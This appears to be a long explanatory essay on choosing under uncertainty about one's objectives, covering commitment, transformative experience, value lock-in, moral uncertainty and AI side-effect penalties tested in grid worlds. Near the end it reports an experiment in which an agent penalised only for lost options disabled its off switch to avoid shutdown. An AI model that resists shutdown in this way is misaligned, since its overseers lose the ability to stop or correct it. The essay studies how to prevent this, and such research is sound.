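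She may not know whether she will learn the truth or be swayed by a good talker. Let r be the chance that she learns the truth. An open choice is worth 3r + 0.6(1 − r), which is more than 1 if r is above one sixth. A fairly small chance of learning is enough to justify keeping the choice open, because choices unrelated to her objective are still right some of the time. If the stranger always talked her into the wrong choice, she would build exactly when the valley mattered, and the open choice would be worth 0.4 × (−5) = −2. She should then keep it open only if r is above 60%.

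A better contract might treat a change of mind that comes from learning differently from one that comes from persuasion. Suppose r is 50% and the stranger always misleads her. An open choice is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and a rigid contract is worth 1. A contract that let her withdraw only with the consent of an adviser who could tell learning from persuasion would be worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The reason to bind oneself is often to guard against particular influences, and a contract that guards only against those gives up less than a rigid one.

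### Choices that change the chooser

Some commitments work by changing what the agent wants. If the landowner moved into the valley, she might grow so attached to it that she would never build there, even though no contract prevented her. She could move away at any time, but she might no longer want to.

Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, suggests that decision theory suits middle-sized decisions and may not suit very large ones. She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Whether he chose rightly seems to depend on whether one asks him before or after he had the child. An essay from Oxford University Press (2021) explains her argument in terms of a *rationality base*, the beliefs and desires people use to make decisions. A cost-benefit calculation has to start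 from that base, and a big decision changes it.

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* revived the subject, and Villiger's 2024 article of the same name surveys the debate that followed. Paul argues that an experience such as becoming a parent can teach people something they couldn't learn any other way, and can change what they care about most. Paul concludes that someone deciding whether to have a child can't know how good it would be for her, so she can't choose by calculating expected utilities in the usual way.

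The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that a woman deciding whether to have a child can treat the unknown utility as one more uncertainty. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate his method with figures. If 40% of parents put the value of having children at 2 and 60% put it at 4, she can use 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. An agent unsure of its objective already averages in this way. The method needs the same common scale, in this case across different people, and it assumes that she resembles the parents who gave the figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Sarah Moss's worry about this assumption. Half of all mothers might describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural might. A woman who isn't sure which group she belongs to doesn't know that her own chance is a half.

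Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli argue that a person deciding whether to have a child may not need to know what parenthood is like. In their example, her partner's wish for a child counts for 40% of the decision, her finances count for 35%, split evenly between the two options, and the experience of parenthood counts for the remaining 25%. Having a child scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. Not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, even if the experience counts entirely against having a child. Learning what parenthood is like would therefore not change her decision. When Reuter and Messerli asked people for their own weights, most gave the experience less than half. Critics later found evidence that people give it so little weight because it is hard to evaluate, not because they care little about it. If so, the experience may matter more than those answers suggest.

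Paul proposes asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like. Strohmaier and Messerli object that she also wants people to choose authentically, which for her means imagining the outcomes from the inside. They argue that choosing to discover something unknown doesn't involve this.

Even someone who could foresee everything would still have to decide which of her preferences should count. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Anne, who wants to go on travelling but expects that if she had a baby, she would prefer to have settled down. There are three main answers:

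- **Her present preferences.** Yoaav Isaacs holds that she should maximise expected utility by her current lights, so she should keep travelling.
- **Her preferences about her preferences.** On Ullmann-Margalit's view, she should ask whether she would rather be a person who wants to travel or a person who wants a family.
- **A weighted average.** Pettigrew would have her combine her past, present and possible future preferences.

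Each answer has awkward consequences. In an example from another essay on Oxford University Press's blog, someone who loves Disney World today and considers only her present preferences will pay a high price for a pass that becomes valid when she is 80. Sebo and Paul note in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that a big decision can also change people's preferences about their preferences. Many parents come to prefer having had the child they have. An average requires weights, and Anne can't determine from her evidence what they should be.

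The dispute directly affects how much an agent loses by committing. Suppose the landowner will learn nothing, but her tastes will change before the second period. She will care more about income with probability 0.6 and more about the valley with probability 0.4. By her present average objective, building is worth 1 whatever she comes to want, so committing to build is worth 1 and leaving the choice open is worth 0.6. By her later preferences, the commitment is still worth 1, but an open choice is worth 3. If she gives weight w to her later preferences and 1 − w to her present ones, the open choice is worth 0.6(1 − w) + 3w.

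This is the formula for the persuasive stranger with w in place of r, so she should again keep her options open if w is above one sixth. But r is a probability, which she can estimate from evidence such as how and why her opinions have changed before. The weight w is how much her later self's wishes should matter to her, and two people who agreed about all the facts could still disagree about it.

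### Fixing the values of a society

A society can also bind its successors through constitutions, treaties and what it teaches children. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, uses American energy policy to illustrate the risk of treating present preferences as permanent. By 1973, planners gave the environment more weight than they had in 1953, and nobody in 1953 could have foreseen how much more. He thinks planners in 1953 should still have allowed for some kind of change. He suggests that decision makers do sometimes reject the plan that looks best by present standards in favour of one that is easier to adjust.

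The largest commitment of this kind would fix a society's values for thousands of years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this *value lock-in* and argues that people should avoid it while they may still be badly wrong about what matters. A society that had fixed its values when most people accepted slavery could not have abolished it later.

The loss from a commitment grows in proportion to its length. If the landowner's contract bound her for 100 periods instead of one, she would lose 200 points by signing instead of 2, because she would go without the benefit of the news in every period. A one-off bonus just large enough to justify the short contract would be far too small to justify the long one.

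This argument assumes that later generations will use their freedom well. Witsenhausen considers judging today's plans by the standards of the last committee to review them. He says this makes sense if there is a right answer and people come to know it better with experience, but calls that "an optimistic assumption", which historians would accept at best as a slight trend among vast fluctuations. If later generations are likely to judge worse, their mistakes also recur in every period, so a longer horizon increases both the possible gains and losses from openness without changing how likely learning must be to justify it. By the landowner's figures, that chance must be above one in six if successors' errors would be unrelated to the truth, and above 60% if they would reliably get it wrong.

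The higher threshold seems too pessimistic for most purposes, since it requires later people to choose worse than at random. But a society's present values may be better supported than the landowner's guess. If her credence in income were 0.9, committing to build would be worth 4 a period, and leaving the choice open would be worth only 4.5 even if her successors were certain to learn her true objective. If successors who didn't learn it built with probability 0.9, leaving the choice to them would be worth 3.6, so an open choice would be better than committing only if the chance of learning were above 44%. A society has more reason to bind its successors on matters where it has good grounds for confidence, such as banning slavery, than where it is guessing.

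Weikard (1996), in *Sustainable Freedom of Choice*, gives a reason for keeping choices open that doesn't depend on how well later people choose. He argues that looking after the welfare of future generations isn't enough, because it leaves no room for their autonomy. On this view, a society that correctly worked out what its descendants would need, and arranged for them to have nothing else, would still have wronged them. Someone who accepts this has to add the value of the descendants' freedom to the open choice, so a smaller chance of learning something is enough to justify it. How much smaller depends on how much freedom is worth when people use it badly, and Weikard's critics and supporters could reasonably disagree widely about that.

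Leaving the choice open doesn't guarantee that it stays open. If each generation had a 1% chance of producing a group that fixed its own values permanently, the chance of this happening within 100 generations would be about 63%. MacAskill therefore accepts that a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in later. A constitution might protect free speech and elections while leaving most other questions to each generation of voters, or it might require two votes several years apart for any amendment. Requiring two votes filters out passing enthusiasms, as the landowner's adviser filters out the stranger's influence, but it also delays genuine corrections. If the landowner had to keep building for one more period before she could act on what she had learned, she would lose 2 points on average, as much as she loses under the developer's contract.

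## Does the answer change when the uncertainty is moral, or when the agent does not average?

People drafting a constitution may be unsure what is right, as well as what their successors will want. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that they should treat moral doubts much as they treat doubts about facts. An option's *choiceworthiness* under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its *expected choiceworthiness* is the average of its choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each. When the theories share a common scale, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

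This rule again averages the candidate objectives, which are now moral theories. An agent that follows it and has nothing to learn will therefore choose as if it were certain of the average theory.

MacAskill and colleagues support the rule with cases where the kind of uncertainty doesn't seem to matter. Suppose a friend offers someone a dollar if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit isn't random, but 10 cents is a fair price for the bet until she works it out. Or suppose a diner thinks it wrong to eat any animal that counts as a person, and isn't sure whether chickens do. She may not know whether her doubt concerns what chickens can experience or what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to settle which it was before deciding whether to order chicken.

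### When a minority view decides

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that failing to give to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues ask how confident someone must be in this view before she should act on it. They use an estimate that giving $3,200 to a malaria charity saves a child's life. Most people think it would be wrong to refuse to spend $3,200 to save a child from drowning, and MacAskill and colleagues think this holds even if the child had only a one in ten chance of drowning without the money. So if Singer is right, keeping the money is at least ten times as serious a mistake as giving it away is if he is wrong.

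On that basis, anyone with a credence of at least 10% in Singer's view should give. They are much less sure of the judgment if the money prevented only a one in a hundred chance of drowning, so the ratio may be below 100. If so, someone with a credence below 1% should keep her money.

Suppose giving is worth 0 either way, while keeping the money is worth 1 if Singer is wrong and −10 if he is right. If her credence in his view is 0.2, keeping the money is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, so she should give, even though she is 80% sure that she has no such duty. Singer's view changes her decision by lowering the average. Someone certain that keeping the money was worth −1.2 would also give, so the decision isn't sensitive to uncertainty in the sense used here.

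A common objection is that this is too demanding of people. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is double counting. If a duty seems too demanding to be real, that is a reason to give it low credence, and the calculation already includes that credence.

Some moral doubts are only about whether to give one side extra weight. Many people think a friend's welfare matters more than a stranger's, and many think the two matter equally, but almost nobody thinks the stranger's matters more. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in equal weight and 0.2 in double weight for friends should therefore give a friend's welfare 1.2 times the weight of a stranger's. MacAskill and colleagues argue in the same way for extra weight on helping the worse off and on relieving suffering.

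Considering one moral risk at a time can easily lead an agent to the wrong choice, because minority views can also conflict. A small credence that eating meat is gravely wrong seems to favour a vegetarian diet. A small credence in Singer's view that we are obliged to give money to save lives would count against the diet if it cost an extra $1.53 a week, which over forty years would add up to the price of saving a life.

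### A common scale for moral theories

All of these calculations compare the stakes under one theory with the stakes under another. In Houlding's earlier example, option X was worth 2 and option Y was worth 4 under one objective, while X was worth 1 and Y was worth 0 under another, equally likely objective. Tripling the values under the second objective changed the choice from Y to X.

Houlding discusses a remedy from Boutilier for cases where every candidate objective has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. The agent fixes one value for the best outcome and another for the worst, and uses those values under every objective. This can't help with X and Y, because each is best under one objective and worst under the other, as outcomes often are under different moral theories.

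The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving the best available option the same value under every theory, and doing the same for the worst, even when theories disagree about which options those are. With X and Y, the result is a tie. The proposal works badly where theories plainly differ in how much is at stake. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories both value total human welfare, but only the second also values the welfare of other animals. A population of 100 humans is worth 100 under both, and adding 800 animals raises the value to 500 under the second. Applied to these outcomes, Lockhart's method scales down the second theory's values so that its best outcome is also worth 100. The 100 humans alone are then worth only 20 under that theory, although the two theories agreed about the value of humans.

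A natural alternative is to set the scale using something the theories agree on. This works for the two theories about animals. It fails for utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both theories make saving two similar people twice as good as saving one, so we could try to set the scale by treating saving one person as equally valuable under both. But the scale then depends on which person we choose. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. For someone aged 16, nine more years are worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. For someone aged 64, they are worth 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

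MacAskill and colleagues favour a universal scale of choiceworthiness that exists independently of any theory. On this account, "utilitarianism" names a family of theories that rank everything identically but differ in how much is at stake overall. Someone who has valued her family above strangers might come to think everyone counts equally. She might conclude that her family matters less than she had thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always did. Both conclusions lead to the same ranking, but much more is at stake under the second.

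The choice between such versions can reverse a verdict. MacAskill and colleagues consider a diner who enjoys chicken more than a vegetarian meal. He is unsure between ordinary morality, which they suppose counts human welfare 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, and a view that counts the two equally, to which he gives some credence. The equal-weight view could mean that animals matter far more than he thought, or that humans matter far less.

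| Meal | Ordinary morality | Equal, because animals matter more | Equal, because humans matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

When he is unsure whether ordinary morality or the first version of equality is right, he should eat the vegetarian meal if his credence in equality exceeds 0.9%. With the second version, he should eat the chicken unless that credence exceeds 98.9%. If he is also unsure which version of equality is right, he can divide his credence between them, and even 5% in the first, high-stakes version is enough to make the vegetarian meal the right choice.

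This makes the scale one more moral question on which to have credences, but leaves open what evidence should determine which version he believes. He can rule out absurd scales, such as one on which a year of healthy life matters a million times more to a prioritarian than to a utilitarian. But many decisions will depend on which of several fairly plausible scales he chooses.

### Theories with enormous stakes

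A tiny credence in one theory can outweigh everything else if the stakes under that theory are large enough. The philosopher Brian Hedden gives the example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, so that total happiness doubled. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, an uncertain agent should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure that only the average matters. Hedden thinks this is crazy. Choosing a different scale doesn't remove the problem, because on some scales the average view dominates instead.

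MacAskill and colleagues reply that people accept such domination when they are uncertain about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility rightly dominated the decision whether to run the test. Nobody would have argued that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed just because it would otherwise carry too much weight in the decision.

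The reply doesn't help with infinite stakes. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie, and has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means infinitely bad, he must not lie, however small his credence. But he should also have some credence that letting people die is infinitely bad. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely bad and some chance of being infinitely good, so none has a defined average.

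MacAskill and colleagues answer that factual uncertainty raises the same difficulty, since no one can be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. This fairly defends treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it gives Doug no way to choose. They also suggest that the theories might agree on how bad a lie is, rather than on how good saving a life is. Lives then matter infinitely less under absolutism than under utilitarianism. By their figures, Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

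### Rules that do not average

Someone troubled by these results might give up averaging. Suppose the landowner knows her own tastes but is unsure whether wild land has value apart from its value to people. She must make a final decision without learning anything more.

| Option | Only people matter (0.6) | Wild land matters too (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build across the valley | 10 | −20 | −2 |
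| Build on part of it | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Leave it wild | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she averages, she should build on part of the valley. Someone certain that the three options are worth −2, 1 and 0 should do the same. The next table scores each option under several other rules. The last column shows whether someone following the rule might choose differently from someone certain of the average.

| Rule | Build across | Build on part | Leave wild | Choice | Can uncertainty change a one-off choice? |
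|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | −2 | 1 | 0 | Part | No |
| Likeliest theory | 10 | 5 | 0 | Across | Yes |
| Variance voting | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.34 | Across | No, once she has set the scale |
| Maximin | −20 | −5 | 0 | Wild | Yes |
| Risk-weighted utility | −9.2 | −1.4 | 0 | Wild | Yes |
| Levi's rule | Admissible | Admissible | Admissible | Any of the three | Yes |

Edward Gracely defended **following the likeliest theory** in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended a more elaborate version. The rule's great advantage is that the landowner never has to compare one theory's stakes with another's. For the same reason, she would build across the whole valley even if the −20 were −20,000.

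What the rule recommends also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she notices that "only people matter" covers two views that differ about, say, inheritance, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The view that wild land matters is now the likeliest, so she should leave the valley wild, even though she has learned nothing new about the valley. Gustafsson and Torpman would count two views as one only if she is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that this would divide a real person's credence among a huge number of theories. Someone might have a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different forms of prioritarianism. That person would have to act as a utilitarian even where all 98 forms of prioritarianism imply that they shouldn't.

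**Variance voting.** MacAskill and colleagues propose this method for theories that measure how much better one option is than another but have no common scale. The agent rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same variance, a standard measure of spread, and then averages them. For the landowner, the scores 10, 5 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the scores −20, −5 and 0 become −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. Building across the valley is worth 0.6 × 1.22 − 0.4 × 1.37, or about 0.19.

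The argument for this rule is that it gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Lockhart's method does not seem to do this. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes involve billions of lives, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If both theories are given the same range across all possible choices, a lie is as bad under the ban as the torment of billions is under the utilitarian theory. She must then tell the truth to a murderer who asks where her family is. Equal variance reduces this effect, because the absolute ban rates almost every option as either best or worst.

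Variance voting still averages, but it first rescales each theory's values using the options in front of the agent. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer this to using all conceivable options, since nobody could calculate a variance over those. An irrelevant option can therefore change her choice. Suppose the landowner could also give the valley to a nature trust, which is worth −40 if only people matter and 0 if wild land matters too. This is never better than leaving the valley wild. But it widens the first theory's range so much that rescaling shrinks that theory's differences between her other options. She should now leave the valley wild instead of building across it.

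With only two options, the rule ignores stakes. Each theory's two scores end up the same distance apart, so the rule picks the option with more credence behind it. If Singer's view and its rival had no common scale, a person who was 80% sure that she had no duty to give could keep her money. The influence of minority views therefore depends on assuming that theories are comparable.

Some theories rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill and colleagues use the *Borda rule*, under which an option gains one point for each option it beats and loses one for each that beats it. After weighting these points by her credence in each theory, the landowner's original three options score 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so she should again build across the valley.

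Under **maximin**, an agent judges each option by its worst case, so the landowner again leaves the valley wild. The rule has some appeal when an agent has no idea what credences to assign. But the landowner has credences, and maximin would give the same answer even if her credence that wild land matters fell from 0.4 to one in a million.

**Risk-weighted utility.** Buchak's theory lets an agent be cautious while still taking probabilities into account. In the version used earlier, the value of building on part of the valley is −5 + 0.6² × 10 = −1.4, so the landowner should leave it wild. If her credence that only people matter rose to 0.8, the value would be −5 + 0.8² × 10 = 1.4, and she should build. MacAskill and colleagues are open to weighting moral risks this way if it is also the right way to treat risks about facts. The main drawback is that such an agent will sometimes refuse free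 information, as the landowner did when she refused to hear her friend's opinion.

To use maximin or risk-weighted utility, the landowner also has to compare how good an option is under one theory with how good it is under another. Averaging only requires her to compare the sizes of the differences between options. Suppose she adds 30 to every score in the "wild land matters too" column. The differences between options stay the same, so an agent that averages makes the same choice. But the worst scores become 10, 5 and 0, so maximin now favours building across the valley, and risk-weighted utility does too. Moral theories rarely have a natural zero that she could use to compare scores in this way.

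**Levi's rule.** The philosopher Isaac Levi considered agents whose values conflict and who have no settled way of trading them off. According to London and Mohseni, he thought this could happen because the agents lack time to reconcile their values or because no correct trade-off exists. Under his rule, an option is admissible if it does best under at least one weighted mix of the agent's values. All three of the landowner's options are admissible, because building across the valley is best if wild land gets less than a quarter of the weight, building on part of it is best between a quarter and a half, and leaving it wild is best above a half.

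She then applies a second-order value to choose among them. If she cares about security, she might pick the option with the best worst case, which is to leave the valley wild. Levi's rule can still give a different result from maximin. Suppose the traveller's lake holiday were worth 4 whether she wanted to hike or to swim, while the mountains and the coast were still worth 10 or 0. Maximin would favour the lake, but Levi's rule excludes it because under any mix of the two objectives either the mountains or the coast is worth at least 5.

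The rule doesn't require the agent to invent precise weights, but it often gives little guidance. Two people with the same values and beliefs may choose differently because they use different second-order values. London and Mohseni also object that Levi treats moral inquiry as a search for the right weights on fixed values, even though reflection can change the values themselves.

### What moral inquiry is worth

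MacAskill and colleagues also calculate the value of information about morality. Their main example is the head of a charitable foundation who has $10 million to give away.

She could fund a malaria charity or a campaign that moves hens from cages to cage-free barns. Every $100 provides a year of healthy human life through the charity, or moves 3,800 hens for about a year through the campaign. She is 99% sure that moving the hens has no moral value, and gives a 1% chance that helping one hen is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. The malaria grant is worth 100,000 years. The hen grant would be worth 3.8 million years if hens matter, so its expected value is 38,000 years. Without more information, she should fund the malaria charity.

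If she could learn the truth first, she would have a 1% chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the malaria charity. She should pay up to $3.7 million for it if she can add to her $10 million, or up to 27% of her budget if it is fixed.

Nobody can buy certainty about ethics, so MacAskill and colleagues also suppose that the agent consults the philosophical literature and that the majority opinion there has a fixed probability of being right.

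| Chance that the majority is right | Worth of consulting it |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | Nothing |

Even if the research were 90% reliable, a finding in favour of the hens would raise her credence from 1% to only 8.3%, because most such findings would be false positives. That is still enough to make her switch. If its reliability were below about 73%, no finding would change her choice, so the research would be worthless to her.

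In a second example, a student is choosing between becoming a lawyer, which would let her help 22 relatives, and working for a charity, which would let her save 100 strangers. She has 95% credence that benefits to her family matter 100 times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% credence that they matter equally. By the same method, she should be willing to spend a little over 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics if this would give her the answer. MacAskill and colleagues don't advise her to study for that long, because most of the benefit might come in the first few years, and the years lost from the end of a career may be its most productive.

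These figures depend heavily on how reliable moral inquiry is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating this from how often past study has changed one's moral views for good reasons, and how much difference the changes made. Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may instead be signs of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people often give new moral arguments too much weight, but point out that self-interest and conformity also make people cling to views they should drop. Neither point yields a number, and there is no agreed list of moral truths against which to check philosophers' conclusions. The choice between 90% and 70% is therefore a matter of judgment, and it decides whether the foundation should spend $2.3 million or nothing.

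The calculation also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and does what she concludes she ought to do. If the foundation's head would switch her grant only half the time after learning that hens matter, perfect information would be worth half as much, or $1.85 million. It would be worth nothing if her trustees would never allow the switch.

The value of the knowledge also depends on how the two views are scaled against each other. The example assumes that a human life-year has the same value on both. If human and hen welfare were both worth a hundredth as much on the view that hens matter, the same knowledge would be worth only about $37,000.

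MacAskill and colleagues estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its income on the question of what people ought to do, and they consider further research into it one of the most important moral priorities. They point to past wrongs such as slavery, which most people of the time accepted. Such wrongs are good evidence that present moral views also contain serious mistakes. They also cite the influence of philosophers including Locke, Mill, Marx and Singer, which shows that moral arguments can change what people do, whether or not the arguments are sound.

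## How can these decisions be recognised in practice?

The landowner can check whether her decision is sensitive to her uncertainty by working out her best plan twice, once allowing for what she will learn and once ignoring it. The decision is sensitive if the two plans begin with different options. She has two candidate objectives, two options and two periods, so the check takes a few lines of arithmetic.

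The check becomes impractical for anything much larger. A robot that can move five different boxes around a room of 100 squares could produce more than 800 billion arrangements of itself and the boxes. It would have to work out the best plan for every candidate objective from every arrangement it might leave behind, and predict what it would learn on the way. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that a decision needs care that take less computation to find. Some measure how many options an action removes. Others look for questions whose answers would change the plan, or for situations unlike any the agent has encountered.

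### Measuring lost options

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed three measures of lost options. They wanted robots to avoid *side effects* (changes a task doesn't require) without designers having to list them all. They tested the measures in *grid worlds*, simulated rooms divided into squares.

A small grid world shows how the measures work. A corridor has four squares, with a robot on square 1 and a box on square 2. The robot can walk in either direction and push the box ahead of it, but it can't pull the box or get past it. Its task is to stand on square 2, so it has to push the box once. If it pushes twice, the box is stuck at the end.

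An older method rewards a robot for being able to return to its starting state. Here the robot loses that ability with the first push, so pushing again doesn't reduce its reward any further. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that such a robot would receive the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

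Their alternative, *relative reachability*, counts how many states the robot can no longer reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state the robot compares s with, such as the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. The designer multiplies d by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the task reward.

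At the start, the robot can reach all six arrangements of itself and the box. After one push it can reach five, so the penalty is 1/6. After two pushes it can reach three, so the penalty is 1/2.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in how well the robot could pursue other goals. Their method is *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies some extra reward functions, and the robot's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

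R(s, a) − λ × [Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could collect under extra reward function i after taking action a, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the two extra goals are to have the box on square 3 and to have the robot on square 3, each worth 1 if the robot can achieve it. Both are still possible after the first push, so its penalty is 0. The second push makes the first goal impossible, so its penalty is λ × 1/2.

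In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead receives a bonus for how well it could carry out an unknown later task, starting from wherever it left things. If it finishes its present task in state s, the bonus is

β × Σᵢ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps task i would take from state s, γ is the discount factor and β is the weight on future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal. If we ignore the time each task takes, the robot could still do five sixths of the possible tasks after one push and half of them after two.

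| | Penalty for losing the starting state | Relative reachability | Attainable utility (λ = 1) | Future tasks still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One push | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Two pushes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The future-task bonus closely resembles Kreps's formula for the value of a menu, with each possible goal treated as one of the agent's possible future tastes. It therefore estimates what the agent's remaining options would be worth if the agent learned its next objective after finishing the current one.

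Krakovna and colleagues tested this bonus in rooms where the shortest route damaged something. The table gives the average number of side effects each time the robot did its task.

| Extra reward | Vase in the way | Box in the way | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
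| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with only three boxes. Turner and colleagues' measure should be easier to scale up, because it doesn't compare every state with every other. They used 30 randomly generated reward functions by default, but found that five were enough. Their explanation is that one accident usually interferes with many goals. Spilled paint, for example, makes it harder to achieve anything that requires a clean floor, so a robot that avoids spilling it can protect the correct objective without knowing what that objective is.

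### What the measures miss

All three measures distinguish permanent buildings from ones the landowner can clear at no cost. But they would penalise permanent buildings just as heavily if she were never going to learn anything more, in which case she should build at once. The penalty would also be the same whether her credence that income matters was 0.6, in which case she should wait to learn more, or 0.8, in which case she shouldn't wait. The measures detect irreversibility, which is only part of what makes a decision sensitive. A designer has to account for the rest when setting λ, the weight on the penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's view of how wrong the robot's stated reward might be.

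Counting states also exaggerates harmless changes. Suppose a path has ten dry leaves and a vase on it, and each can be whole or broken. If the robot crushes one leaf, it loses half the states it could have reached, just as it would if it broke the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback, but the designer then still has to find out something about the true objective.

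A reversible action can do serious harm and still receive no penalty under undiscounted relative reachability. For example, if the valley matters more to the landowner, she loses 5 points in every period that it has buildings on it, even if she can clear them later at no cost.

The choice of baseline causes further problems. Suppose a robot in a sushi restaurant compares the world with its starting state. If a diner is about to eat a dish from the conveyor belt, the robot has a reason to take the dish away, because the starting state can't be restored once the dish is eaten. This reason disappears if the robot instead compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing. But with that baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Some versions of the penalty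 produced this behaviour in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 tests.

Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, which removes both of these incentives. This *stepwise* baseline has its own faults. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee on board, so a robot driver would incur no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Or suppose a robot opens the front door on its way to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door behind it. The robot incurs a penalty for opening the door, but once the door is open, doing nothing would also result in a broken vase, so it has no reason to shut the door. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method runs the comparison from the beginning instead, but leaves the designer to decide what counts as doing nothing.

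Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot about to be shut down could achieve more by disabling its off switch than by doing nothing. In their tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while one penalised for both left it alone. Penalising both gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown even if it has nothing left to learn from people, but it also discourages the robot from making changes that people would welcome.

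### Later work on side effects

Later researchers have tried to replace some of the arbitrary choices. A robot that uses *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) estimates how much effort its actions will add to the tasks it is likely to receive next. In one example, the robot has to move a white block out of the way. A short-sighted planner puts the block on the blue area, which the next task needs, and then has to move it again. The anticipatory planner moves it straight to the white area, which takes slightly more effort at first. This method is closer to the exact test than treating every state as an equally likely goal, provided that future tasks resemble the ones the robot has prepared for.

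The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to set by hand. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a small λ allowed side effects, while a λ above 1 stopped the robot from finishing its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts λ while the system is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method can also use other scores in place of the attainable rewards. A limit on the rate is useful when the system can survive individual mistakes, but less reassuring if a single mistake would be disastrous.

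In a talk (slides published by the Future of Life Institute, 2019), Krakovna asked whether measuring side effects was useful at all, or whether agents could simply learn from people to avoid them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) takes the second approach for a robot that doesn't know that pushing a box across a rug will dirty the rug. The robot can learn from the user's feedback, or the user can change the surroundings to prevent the problem.

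### Asking only where the answer matters

A robot that asked about every possible side effect would burden its user with questions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how a robot can work out which questions are worth asking. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it mustn't change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain ones alone until the user gives permission to change them.

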